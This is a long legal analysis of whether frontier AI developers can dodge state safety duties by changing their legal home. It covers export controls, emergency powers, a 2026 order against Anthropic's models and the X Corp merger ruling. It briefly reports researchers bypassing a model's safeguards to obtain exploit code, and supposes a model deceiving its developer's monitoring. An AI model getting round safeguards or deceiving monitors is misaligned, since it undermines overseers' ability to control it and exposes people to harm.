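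Most of the reasons companies give for changing their legal homes are unrelated to safety. Criteo, an online advertising company, moved from France to Luxembourg by conversion in July 2026 and plans to move to the United States by merger in January 2027. Criteo (2026) gave reasons that would appeal to investors: a chance to join American stock indices, more freedom to buy back its own shares and lower fees. German start-ups often put an American holding company above the German one for similar reasons. *Quick bite US Flips*, a guide to the practice by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists access to venture capital, a route to the American stock markets and an easier sale to an American buyer.

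In the United States, the best-known departures are from Delaware, long the leading state for company law. A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026), a law firm's survey of these moves, reports that Texas had 26 reincorporation proposals in all of 2025 and more than that in 2026 by mid-April. Dell's shareholders approved a move from Delaware to Texas in June. In July, four energy companies with a combined equity value of about $89 billion announced they would do the same.

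The headline numbers overstate the opposition to Delaware. ExxonMobil, one of the largest companies to choose Texas in 2026, was leaving New Jersey, not Delaware. Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake had enough votes to guarantee Dell's move regardless of how other shareholders voted. The four energy companies are partnerships and a limited liability company, so they already had broad freedom to limit their managers' duties by contract. Proposed moves can also fail, as when shareholders of Texas Capital Bancshares rejected one in April after two firms that advise investors on voting recommended against it.

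Much of Texas's appeal comes from its rules on shareholder lawsuits. A 2025 law lets a company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on its behalf. Southwest Airlines adopted such a minimum, and a federal court then dismissed a suit by a man with 100 shares who objected to the end of free checked bags. ExxonMobil's stated reason for moving was that its headquarters, most of its senior executives and about 30% of its workforce were already in Texas.

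This is some evidence that companies move their legal home when doing so changes the rules that bind them. The law on shareholders and directors follows the legal home, so a company that leaves Delaware comes under different law. Safety duties, however, mostly depend on where a company works or sells, so a developer that moved from Delaware to Texas would have the same duties under SB 53. If a legislature tied safety duties to incorporation, the Delaware experience suggests that companies would soon take those duties into account when choosing where to incorporate.

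Delaware also offers evidence that the prospect of losing companies can affect how a state makes and applies its law. Its legislature amended its company law in 2025 to give companies with a controlling shareholder more certainty, and one of its judges has since enforced a Tesla bylaw that sends shareholder suits to Texas. A&O Shearman presents these steps as part of an assertive response by the state. Legislators had other reasons to want a clear law, but the departures probably played a part.

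### Threats against AI safety laws

OpenAI warned that SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, would drive companies out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no company had to act on the warning. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, which they say made use of the innovation race. They do not separate the fear that companies would leave from the wider fear of falling behind, so it is difficult to tell how much OpenAI's warning contributed.

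Companies don't leave when their threat to move works, so a count of companies that moved will miss the cases in which the possibility of moving had the most effect. But a veto that follows a threat may not be due to it, since governors hear many other objections to a bill.

Senator Wiener answered only half of the warning when he reassured legislators that they could still regulate a company that left. His reply did not address the loss of jobs and tax revenue, which a governor may care about more.

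Under SB 53, Larkfield would still owe the same duties if only the parent company moved, so a threat to move it should not worry California officials. A threat to move the engineers would be more serious, but it would also cost far more to carry out.

Some companies have blamed European regulation for their choice of home. IO+'s *European tech exodus* (2026) reports that Bird, a Dutch communications company, announced in February 2025 that it would move its headquarters to the United States because of overregulation. Job van der Voort, a co-founder of Remote, which helps companies hire staff abroad, gave a similar reason for setting up in San Francisco instead of the Netherlands in 2019. Neither company was complaining about AI safety duties. Figures on relocation also leave out companies like Remote, which start elsewhere and so never have to move.

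American companies that dislike European rules tend to threaten to leave the market instead of moving their legal homes. Signal, the messaging service, has said it would leave the EU market rather than weaken its encryption, and the network company Cloudflare threatened to leave Italy after a €14 million fine. Apple and Meta went further and held back AI models from Europe, citing its "unpredictable" regulation. All four already had their legal homes outside the EU, so moving them could not have helped. They could only withhold their products, and a company that does so loses its customers there.

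### Langdock's move to Germany

Langdock, a Berlin start-up, moved in the opposite direction, announcing in September 2026 that it had moved its parent company from the United States to Germany. It does not train frontier models but gives businesses access to other companies' models in a form meant to comply with European privacy law. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) put the cost of the move in the millions. Langdock plans to spend a further €10–15 million on a data centre.

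Langdock has an American parent because of how it raised money. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Start-up in Berlin* traces the parent to Y Combinator, an American investor that backed Langdock in 2023 and sets up all its companies in the same way to make things easy for other investors. The parent was already in Delaware when Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025) appeared, but hardly anyone noticed until an Austrian student found it in the company register in June 2026. A regulator can be just as poorly informed, which is a good reason for the ownership statements that New York and Illinois require.

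*Gegen den Trend* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa in the Rhein-Zeitung, says Langdock moved its legal home for strategic reasons and because of legal risk. Business customers worried that the CLOUD Act and the Patriot Act could give American authorities access to their data. The report calls the move unusual because European founders more often go to the United States for venture capital and lower taxes on profits.

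Langdock's customers believed that a parent company's legal home affects which government can get at its records. This belief is central to the view that moving weakens a regulator, though Langdock was not avoiding safety duties. Acting on the belief was worth millions to Langdock, which had yearly recurring revenue of €40–50 million, so a much richer frontier developer could easily afford to do the same.

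It is less clear whether the move gives the customers what they want. *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* (Steiger, 2026), a Swiss lawyer's account, describes how a new German holding company took over the shares of the operating company in Berlin. The former American parent still exists as a limited liability company, although the press reported that Langdock had converted it. Langdock also still relies mainly on American computing and AI services, so American authorities might seek the same data from its suppliers.

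### Austria's proposal to host Anthropic

In June 2026 Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, about attracting Anthropic to Europe. A US order had led the company to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone outside the United States. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pröll urged the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values.

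Pröll wanted to keep Europeans from losing access to the technology. He did not offer lighter safety duties, and Anthropic would have been moving towards one of the strictest AI laws in the world. If the company had accepted, American regulators might have had a harder time reaching its directors and records, and European regulators would have had an easier one. A move of this kind shifts power from one regulator to another, so its effect on safety depends a good deal on which of them would use that power better.

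Telegraph India reported that Pröll's letter did not explain how the EU could do this, that he expected scepticism, and that Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment. Agreement between Anthropic and the EU might not have been enough, because a government willing to stop foreigners from using a company's models might also try to stop the company from leaving.

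## The view that the state being left can stop the move

Austria's offer to Anthropic would have meant little if the US government could stop the company from leaving. Redwood Research argues that the president can block a frontier developer's departure with powers he already has, and probably would. If so, regulators would rarely have to pursue a developer abroad, and a company would gain nothing by threatening to leave.

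The argument is about a company that leaves the US completely. If the company kept renting computers from American cloud providers, the US government could still put pressure on it by ordering those providers to stop serving it.

### Chips, money, intellectual property and staff

Chips are the hardest of these to move. The president controls the list of items that need an export licence, and a company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them even if it doesn't sell them. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, far fewer than a frontier developer needs, and the government can easily watch the data centres that hold most of the developer's chips. If the company left its chips behind and tried to buy new ones, the government could press manufacturers not to sell to it by threatening their supply of American equipment and software.

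The president could also freeze the company's funds. Almost every large international bank does business in the United States and would not want to lose that business, so the company might struggle even to pay salaries.

A company might accept those losses and try to rebuild abroad around its models. Redwood Research replies that taking the weights would be illegal and hard to hide, because people would wonder how a very capable model had appeared without a long training run. The executives responsible could go to prison.

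The argument is weakest for staff. A whole workforce cannot move in secret, but Redwood Research identifies no power to stop an engineer from taking a job in Zurich. It claims instead that what engineers know would not be enough to compete with American companies that still had the weights and the chips.

A president also has to want to use these powers. Redwood Research compares a frontier developer leaving to the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects officials, Congress and the public to support stopping it. It thinks the government would act even if the destination were an ally, since the United States has used sanctions to make the EU comply with US policy on Iran. The government has been fairly relaxed about selling chips abroad, but those sales bring profits into the country, while a developer's departure would move some profits out.

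Keeping a company in the country is also easier than taking it over. According to Redwood Research, a president needs the consent of Congress to seize private property, but not to change export controls or declare an emergency.

### What the export rules require

The chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before BIS can stop a transfer, four conditions must hold:

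1. The company is transferring goods, software or technology. BIS long advised that renting out computing power was a service and fell outside the rules.
2. The transfer is an export. Sending something abroad counts, and so does releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export.
3. A licence requirement applies. It may come from the published list of controlled items, the destination, the intended user or use, or a letter that BIS sends to a single company.
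4. The company has no licence. It can apply for one, and the State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications.

The government's quickest tool is the "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. BIS can send the letter privately and with immediate effect. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS could send Larkfield a letter the same day it learned of the company's plans.

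BIS still needs a basis in the regulations, such as a risk that a foreign military intelligence agency will use the item. The rules also exempt widely available software, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. BIS would therefore struggle to control weights that anyone can download.

### What the emergency powers require

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers more kinds of transaction, but the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. He can then freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, or block transactions in it. The property can be money, shares or intellectual property, so the president could use the act against a company that moved without taking any chips.

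Redwood Research thinks the two conditions would be easy to meet. A move abroad would almost certainly involve some transaction with a foreigner, and presidents have interpreted the word "threat" broadly. It is easy to imagine a president declaring an emergency over frontier AI leaving American control if a developer is moving its whole operation to a rival country, but an emergency would be harder to justify if the only change is a new holding company in Ireland and the engineers are still in San Francisco.

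The act also has an exception that the export rules lack. Under the Berman Amendment, the president cannot use IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", a category that originally covered materials such as books and films. Lawyers have not settled whether a model or its answers could qualify.

### Export controls on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the list of export-controlled items through the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. A related provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology. A developer that had left the United States might therefore still have needed an American licence to send its next model to another country.

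The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. BIS formally removed the rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The export control list now has no entry specifically for model weights. A developer can probably send ordinary weights to an affiliate in a friendly country without a licence, unless BIS has sent it a letter or another restriction applies. Redwood Research therefore overstates the law when it says moving the intellectual property would be illegal. The government could make it illegal very quickly, but a company that copied its weights abroad before then might have broken no export rule.

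The regulation that abolished 4E091 also tightened the controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The only exception for the United Arab Emirates covers transactions involving organisations that the government has approved in advance.

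Human Progress named Singapore and the Emirates as havens for AI companies. A developer with a data centre in Singapore would lose the exception if it moved its headquarters there, and its suppliers would need licences to send it more chips. The test is where a company has its headquarters, not where it is incorporated, so Larkfield might keep the exception because its executives still work in San Francisco.

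### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

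Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded with an "is informed" letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either version, inside or outside the United States. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

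Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the episode the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

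The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case as put by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

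The Commerce Department did not announce the order or its legal basis, and the public saw the letter only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military intelligence agencies in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He also cited the 2018 act's provision on interim controls for emerging technology.

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he warned of an unacceptable risk of the models reaching such agencies. But he imposed the licence requirement on foreigners from every country and, as Harvard Law Review notes, did not explain what the agencies might use the models for.

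Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had skipped the interagency process and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said assessing the risks was the job of another part of the Commerce Department.

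Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped it once access returned, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

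By then the government had changed course. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both versions, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick noted the company's commitments to address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity, and reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those commitments.

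### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick assumed in his order that a foreigner who asks a model a question and gets an answer has received an export. The Harvard Law Review doubts this because the user never sees the weights or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

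The department could reply that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Rozenshtein finds the government's legal position plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build hacking tools, might themselves count as controlled technology. But he too thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export. A bill to extend the controls to remote access passed the House in January 2026 but has not become law. The House vote suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover remote access.

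The government would have a stronger case against a company that was moving its model weights abroad. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. If Larkfield copied its weights from San Francisco to a server in its new home country, the copy would leave the United States, and the government's case would not depend on how the law treats questions and answers.

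Moving its legal home could even bring a company under such an order. Lutnick restricted access by foreign persons as the EAR defines them, and Harvard Law Review explains that the definition includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. Larkfield's parent would be such an organisation after the move. If BIS issued a similar order, Larkfield's engineers in California might need a licence to give the parent its own model.

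### A move that leaves the computers behind

Larkfield is attempting only a partial departure and can keep using computers in the United States. The federal government could still cut off those computers or freeze the company's bank accounts, but Larkfield may not want to escape federal power. If its aim is to make its records and directors harder for California to reach, it has no reason to move the computers.

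The two sets of powers would apply differently to each part of such a move.

| | Export rules | Emergency powers |
|---|---|---|
| Parent company | Probably no help, since no goods, software or technology leave the country | Could block the share transfers if foreigners are involved |
| Ownership of the intellectual property | Probably no help against the contract alone; could stop the parent from receiving the weights or source code | Could block the contract |
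| Safety records | Could stop the transfer of any controlled technology in them | Could block the transfer, unless a court treated the records as informational materials |

The export rules are therefore a poor tool for stopping a change of legal home, although BIS could make the new parent much less useful by denying it the model. To stop the change itself, the president would probably have to declare an emergency over a reorganisation that did not move the technology.

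Renting chips would also help a company that had moved further than Larkfield. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips rented time on them in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In its November 2026 rule, BIS restricted exports of chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, so a developer that moved to Switzerland could still rent.

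BIS might try to extend the restriction to a developer that had left, but it could face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau had the authority to issue all of the November rule, given that it had previously urged Congress to pass the remote access bill. The firm also sees signs that government departments disagreed about issuing the rule, which is a reason for some caution about the political unity Redwood Research expects.

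### Gradual moves and challenges in court

A slow move would be harder to block than a sudden one. A developer could open an office in London, train its next model in Norway and change its legal home several years later, when the models it had trained in America were out of date. Each step would look like ordinary expansion. But Redwood Research expects officials to notice and object, and thinks the company would still find it very hard to operate without American banks and suppliers.

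BIS could send a letter at any stage. But acting early would punish a company for growing abroad, and much of the company might already have left if BIS waited. The Biden administration's rule addressed this problem by requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but that requirement has since been dropped.

Courts might also limit the emergency powers. President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs, and the courts ruled against him. In April 2026 the US Court of International Trade ordered customs officials to refund the tariffs, and the government appealed, according to International Trade Insights (2026). Redwood Research thinks the tariff ruling has little bearing on relocation because a tariff is a tax, not a ban. That distinction is reasonable, since the act was written to block transactions. But it does not address the act's exception for informational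 materials, which Legion invoked on behalf of Fable 5 in its complaint.

These cases often end before a judge can settle the main question. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban certain transactions with the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. President Biden revoked the orders the following year, and the parties dropped their lawsuits, as Thompson Hine's *TikTok and WeChat National Security Cases Are Dismissed* (2021) reports. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. If a developer in the middle of a move took two years to win in court, its investors could lose patience before then, so the government may not need a strong legal case to stop the move.

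Using the power also has drawbacks for the United States. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. Rozenshtein adds that keeping foreign employees away from the weights would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit the researchers they need. That restriction would give a developer a much stronger reason to leave than the cost of filing safety reports.

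Few other countries could make the same threats. China has taken action over Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a country like France could not cut a developer off from the dollar or from most of the world's advanced chips. Even for the United States, the argument is much stronger when a company tries to take its chips and weights abroad than when it only changes its legal home.

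### Why blocking a move does not produce safety information

If the president stopped Larkfield from moving, its parent company would stay in Delaware and its safety records in California, where state officials could reach them more easily. But an export control only forbids a company from sending certain things to certain people. Larkfield could comply by sending nothing abroad and still refuse to publish a risk assessment, let in an outside tester or report an incident.

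Export controls also address a different danger, which is foreign access to a model. Lutnick's order still allowed Americans, in principle, to use Fable 5, and Anthropic cut them off only because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. If one of Larkfield's models deceived the company's monitoring in San Francisco, California law could require a report even though nothing had been exported.

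The government did obtain safety commitments from Anthropic. In its post of 30 June, the company promised to give officials early access to its safeguards and to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to tell them about significant ways round those safeguards and to provide staff and computing power for testing. These commitments resemble the duties of disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting in frontier AI laws. But Anthropic made them while it was trying to get its models back, and no statute required them. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, points out that the terms remain undisclosed and that the government set no criteria for reimposing the controls.

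The White House had chosen a voluntary approach only ten days before the order. In an executive order of 2 June, the president told agencies to create a framework through which developers could share new models with the government up to 30 days before release, and said he was not requiring licenses. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

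That threat would worry any developer with many foreign customers or employees, but it would be much weaker against one that used its best model only in San Francisco, with American staff. BIS could also make safety reports a condition of granting a licence, but a company that did not want to export would never need a licence.

California has no export controls of its own, so it would have to rely on a federal government that has been trying to weaken state AI laws. A president might stop Larkfield from leaving to keep its technology in the country, without caring whether the company sent a risk summary to California's Office of Emergency Services.

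## Whether a duty survives a change of legal entity

If Larkfield moves, California officials have to work out which company now owes its safety duties. That depends mostly on whether Larkfield moved by conversion, merger or transfer of assets.

Suppose Larkfield has three matters open in California on the day it moves. It discovered a critical safety incident ten days earlier and has five days left to report it. The state attorney general is investigating whether the company followed its published safety framework. Larkfield also owes a $400,000 penalty for an earlier breach.

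### Conversion

A conversion changes the least because the company remains the same legal person. Under the Delaware Code (2012), a corporation that converts out of the state keeps the obligations and liabilities it incurred before leaving, and the law that applies to earlier events stays the same.

The new home state has to recognise the arriving company as the same one. Nevada's rule, quoted in the Australian judgment *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (Wheelahan, 2024), is that an arriving company is "for all purposes" the same entity as before. Nevada also dates the company's existence from its original formation elsewhere. In Singapore and Hong Kong, registration likewise creates no new legal person, and the company's obligations and any court cases against it continue. Larkfield would therefore still have to report the incident on time, answer the attorney general and pay the penalty.

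A 2019 EU directive lets a company convert from one member state's law to another's, and the company keeps all its obligations. An authority in the country it is leaving must first issue a certificate, and must refuse if it finds that the move has an abusive or fraudulent purpose, such as evading EU or national law. Creditors with older claims can also sue in the country the company left for two years after the move.

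This check is of limited use against a developer that moves to avoid safety duties, because it covers only moves between member states. A developer that left France for Luxembourg would still be subject to the AI Act, so it would escape few safety duties by moving. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that choosing a country for its more favourable company law is not in itself an abuse. Delaware does not test a departing company's motives in this way.

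### Merger

The company that survives a merger normally inherits both the property and the duties of the company it absorbs. The Delaware Code makes the survivor subject to "all the restrictions, disabilities and duties" of each company in the merger. A foreign survivor must also permanently appoint Delaware's secretary of state to receive legal papers, so that people can still sue it there over the old company's obligations.

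After a merger, claims for money generally pass to the surviving company without much trouble. In 2009 a federal judge in Nevada dismissed several companies from a lawsuit because they had merged into another, but let the claims against them continue against the survivor. He called the change of defendant a "nominal difference". Larkfield's unpaid penalty would probably pass the same way.

Whether a duty to answer a regulator's questions also passes is less clear, particularly when the regulator is in a third country. Delaware can determine the effects of a merger under its own law, but an Australian regulator needs an Australian court to accept that one company has taken the other's place.

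### The notice to Twitter

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, can require a social media service to report on how far it has met the government's safety expectations. On 22 February 2023 she sent a notice to Twitter Inc., a Delaware corporation, with 31 questions about child sexual exploitation material. Answers were due on 29 March. Twitter had confirmed beforehand, when her office asked, that Twitter Inc. was the right company to address. On 15 March Twitter Inc. merged into X Corp, a Nevada company, and ceased to exist.

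The commissioner received a report in Twitter Inc.'s name on the due date, but it had gaps. After her staff pointed out the gaps, X Corp supplied more answers on 5 May. In October an official issued an infringement notice for A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each day of the delay. X Corp asked the Federal Court of Australia to declare that it had never been obliged to respond.

X Corp argued from the wording of the Online Safety Act that only the company that received the notice had to comply with it, because the commissioner can send a notice only to the provider of a service. The notice had gone to Twitter Inc., which no longer existed. X Corp also argued that the duty involved doing work by a deadline, which suggested that it applied to the company that had been asked to do the work.

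Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected this argument in four steps:

1. The act requires "a person" to comply. A foreign company is a legal person because of foreign law, so an Australian court must consult that law to decide who the person is. A 1989 Australian statute tells the court to use the law of the place where the company is incorporated.
2. The commissioner wanted him to examine Twitter Inc.'s status under Delaware law, while X Corp wanted him to examine its own status under Nevada law. He agreed with X Corp, because it was the company before the court.
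3. Under Nevada law, a merger ends only the "separate" existence of the absorbed company, and its property, liabilities and pending cases all pass to the survivor at once. He held that inheriting those liabilities was part of X Corp's legal status.
4. Nevada's statute gives the survivor all the "liabilities" of the absorbed company. He found that a Nevada court would probably read this word to include a duty to respond to a regulator, as well as debts.

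X Corp won the argument over which state's law applied and then lost under that law.

Two American lawyers gave evidence on the meaning of "liabilities". X Corp's expert, who practised in Nevada, said a liability was something a company had to pay. He cited a definition in an insurance statute and Nevada's policy that a merger does not transfer a casino licence. The commissioner's expert had handled more than 100 mergers and acquisitions and had never heard anyone argue that only debts pass to the survivor. If only debts passed, he said, companies would use mergers to escape investigations.

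Wheelahan preferred the second view. Companies can merge in Nevada without approval from a court or regulator, so a narrow reading would have let them cancel their duties by private agreement. Nevada's earlier merger statute had also listed "restrictions, disabilities and duties", and legislators replaced it in 1991 to simplify the language. Delaware still uses the older wording, so the commissioner's case would have been easier if the surviving company had been a Delaware one.

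On appeal, X Corp's barrister argued again that Twitter Inc. had ceased to exist and that the commissioner needed to issue a new notice, according to The Nightly's *Elon Musk’s X Corp loses Australian legal fight against eSafety Commissioner*. eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that the Full Court rejected every ground on 31 July 2025.

A new notice might not have been an adequate substitute. The act lets the commissioner ask a provider how far "the provider" met expectations during a past period, and X Corp was not the provider in 2022. The commissioner could more easily ask X Corp about its later conduct, and eSafety sent it a notice about terrorist material in March 2024.

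X Corp eventually admitted that it had left five questions or parts of questions unanswered and answered many others incompletely. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, Wheelahan (2026) ordered X Corp to pay a penalty of A$650,000, the amount both sides had proposed, and A$100,000 towards the commissioner's costs. The maximum penalty was A$687,500. The judge wanted a figure high enough that a large company would not treat it as a cost of doing business, though he accepted that the breach had been short and that this was Twitter's first such notice.

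The commissioner received the missing answers about five weeks after the deadline but waited more than three years for a penalty. The merger therefore delayed the punishment much more than the information. X Corp was still running its service in Australia and chose to cooperate. A developer that had withdrawn from the country might not have sent the missing answers.

### What the ruling leaves open

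Inman Grant said the appeal judgment confirmed that Australian obligations apply "regardless of a foreign company's merger with another foreign company". Wheelahan's reasoning was narrower, because it depended on Nevada law. If Larkfield merged into a company in a country where only debts pass to the surviving company, an Australian court that followed his approach might find that the duty had ended. Australian common law would not transfer the duty either, since a company generally cannot transfer its liabilities without the consent of whoever it owes them to.

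Even the finding about Nevada law could differ in another case, because Australian courts treat foreign law as a fact that the parties must prove. The judge had to decide on the evidence before him and was unimpressed by X Corp's expert, but another company might bring a better one.

A new home state might also try to cancel a company's foreign duties. An English case from the 1950s, which Wheelahan discusses, suggests that this would be difficult. The Greek government had merged a bank that had guaranteed some bonds into a new bank, and had suspended payments on such bonds. The English judges accepted that the new bank had inherited the guarantee, because Greek law determined the new bank's status. They ignored the suspension, because English law governed the bonds and Greece could not change what was owed under English law. An Australian court could similarly let the new home state's law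 decide who inherits an Australian duty without letting it abolish the duty. But a company could argue that a merger law under which duties never pass is a rule about inheritance, even if it has the same effect as abolishing them.

Legislators could avoid most of this uncertainty by stating in the safety law that a developer's successor takes over its duties. Wheelahan noted that the Australian act could have dealt with the question directly but did not. Such a clause would be especially useful for incident reports, because a regulator cannot wait for experts to debate another country's merger law when a report is due in 15 days. The Australian ruling does not bind courts in California, New York or the EU, so they could reach a different answer.

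### Transfer of assets

A transfer of assets is the route most likely to separate a duty from the company able to perform it. The old company and the new one are different legal persons, and the old one does not disappear into the new one. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets does not usually take on its liabilities. Courts make exceptions under a doctrine called successor liability:

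- the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities;
- the sale was really a merger;
- the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller;
- the parties arranged the sale to escape the liabilities.

If Larkfield's new parent had the same shareholders, directors and models as the old one, it would look very much like a continuation of it. California could also point to any emails it could get about avoiding safety duties. But courts developed these exceptions mainly for unpaid debts and injuries, and it is less clear that they would use them to make a buyer write an incident report.

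The old parent would still owe its own duties. Even if it dissolved, it could face civil, criminal or administrative cases for at least three years under section 278 of Delaware's corporation law (reproduced in a company filing, Evelo Biosciences' *Continuation of corporation after dissolution for purposes of suit and winding up*). But it might have no staff to answer the attorney general's questions and no money to pay a penalty. Somebody else would own the unredacted safety records it had to keep for five years.

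| Matter open in California | Conversion | Merger | Transfer of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due in five days | Larkfield still owes it | The survivor owes it if duties pass under the merger law | The old parent owes it; the buyer does only if a successor rule applies |
| Investigation | Continues against the same company | Can probably continue against the survivor | Continues against the old parent, which no longer has the records |
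| Unpaid penalty | Larkfield still owes it | The survivor owes it | The old parent owes it; California could try to make the buyer pay |

SB 53 creates a further difficulty because its duties fall on whoever has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. On the day of the transfer, the new parent has done neither, so it could argue that it owes no duties for the models it bought. That argument would weaken if it fine-tuned those models, and would not help once it began training its next frontier model. This gap in coverage therefore mostly affects old models and past conduct.

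Larkfield's engineers still work for a Californian subsidiary, which remains the same company whichever route the parent takes. If the subsidiary trained the models, California could treat it as a large frontier developer in its own right, since the whole group's revenue counts. Larkfield might reply that the subsidiary was only doing work for the parent. Even so, the attorney general could question the subsidiary in San Francisco while the parent's status was in dispute.

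### Shareholder suits and the move to Texas

The law on shareholders and directors changes when a company moves its legal home, and Tesla's move from Delaware to Texas shows that this can affect even lawsuits that have already begun.

Tesla announced in April 2024 that it would ask shareholders to approve its conversion into a Texas corporation. It also proposed a bylaw requiring shareholders who sue on the company's behalf to do so in Texas. Shareholders filed three such suits in Delaware before the vote, the last on the day of the vote. They accused Elon Musk of insider trading and of diverting Tesla's staff and computer chips to his AI company, xAI, and accused the directors of failing to supervise him. Holders of 63% of the shares then approved the move and the bylaw.

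In *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026), Vice Chancellor Bonnie David of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed three shareholder suits. The shareholders argued that Tesla's old bylaw, which required them to sue in Delaware's courts, still applied. She disagreed, emphasising that Tesla had announced its Texas bylaw before anyone sued and that the bylaw took effect before the defendants appeared in court. She also refused to consider whether Texas law was worse for shareholders, because the company's owners had chosen it. A&O Shearman concludes that companies moving to Texas or Nevada need not worry much about shareholders using Delaware's courts to challenge the move.

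The ruling changed where the shareholders could sue but did not end the directors' responsibility for what they had already done. Delaware's rule on conversions suggests that its law would still govern their earlier conduct, even in a Texas court.

Shareholders can sometimes uncover information that a regulator would want. One of the Tesla shareholders used Delaware law to demand access to the company's internal records more than a year before he sued. A shareholder in Larkfield might do the same if he suspected that its directors had ignored warnings about a dangerous model. After the move, the new home state's company law would mainly determine his rights to see new records and to sue over later decisions, but not California's right to an incident report.

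### Duties created by agreement

A developer can also accept duties in an agreement with a government. OpenAI did so in October 2025, when it negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California over the restructuring of its business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that the company had committed to remain in California. This probably meant keeping its headquarters or operations there, since OpenAI's main companies were already incorporated in Delaware. If so, OpenAI could change its legal home without breaking the promise.

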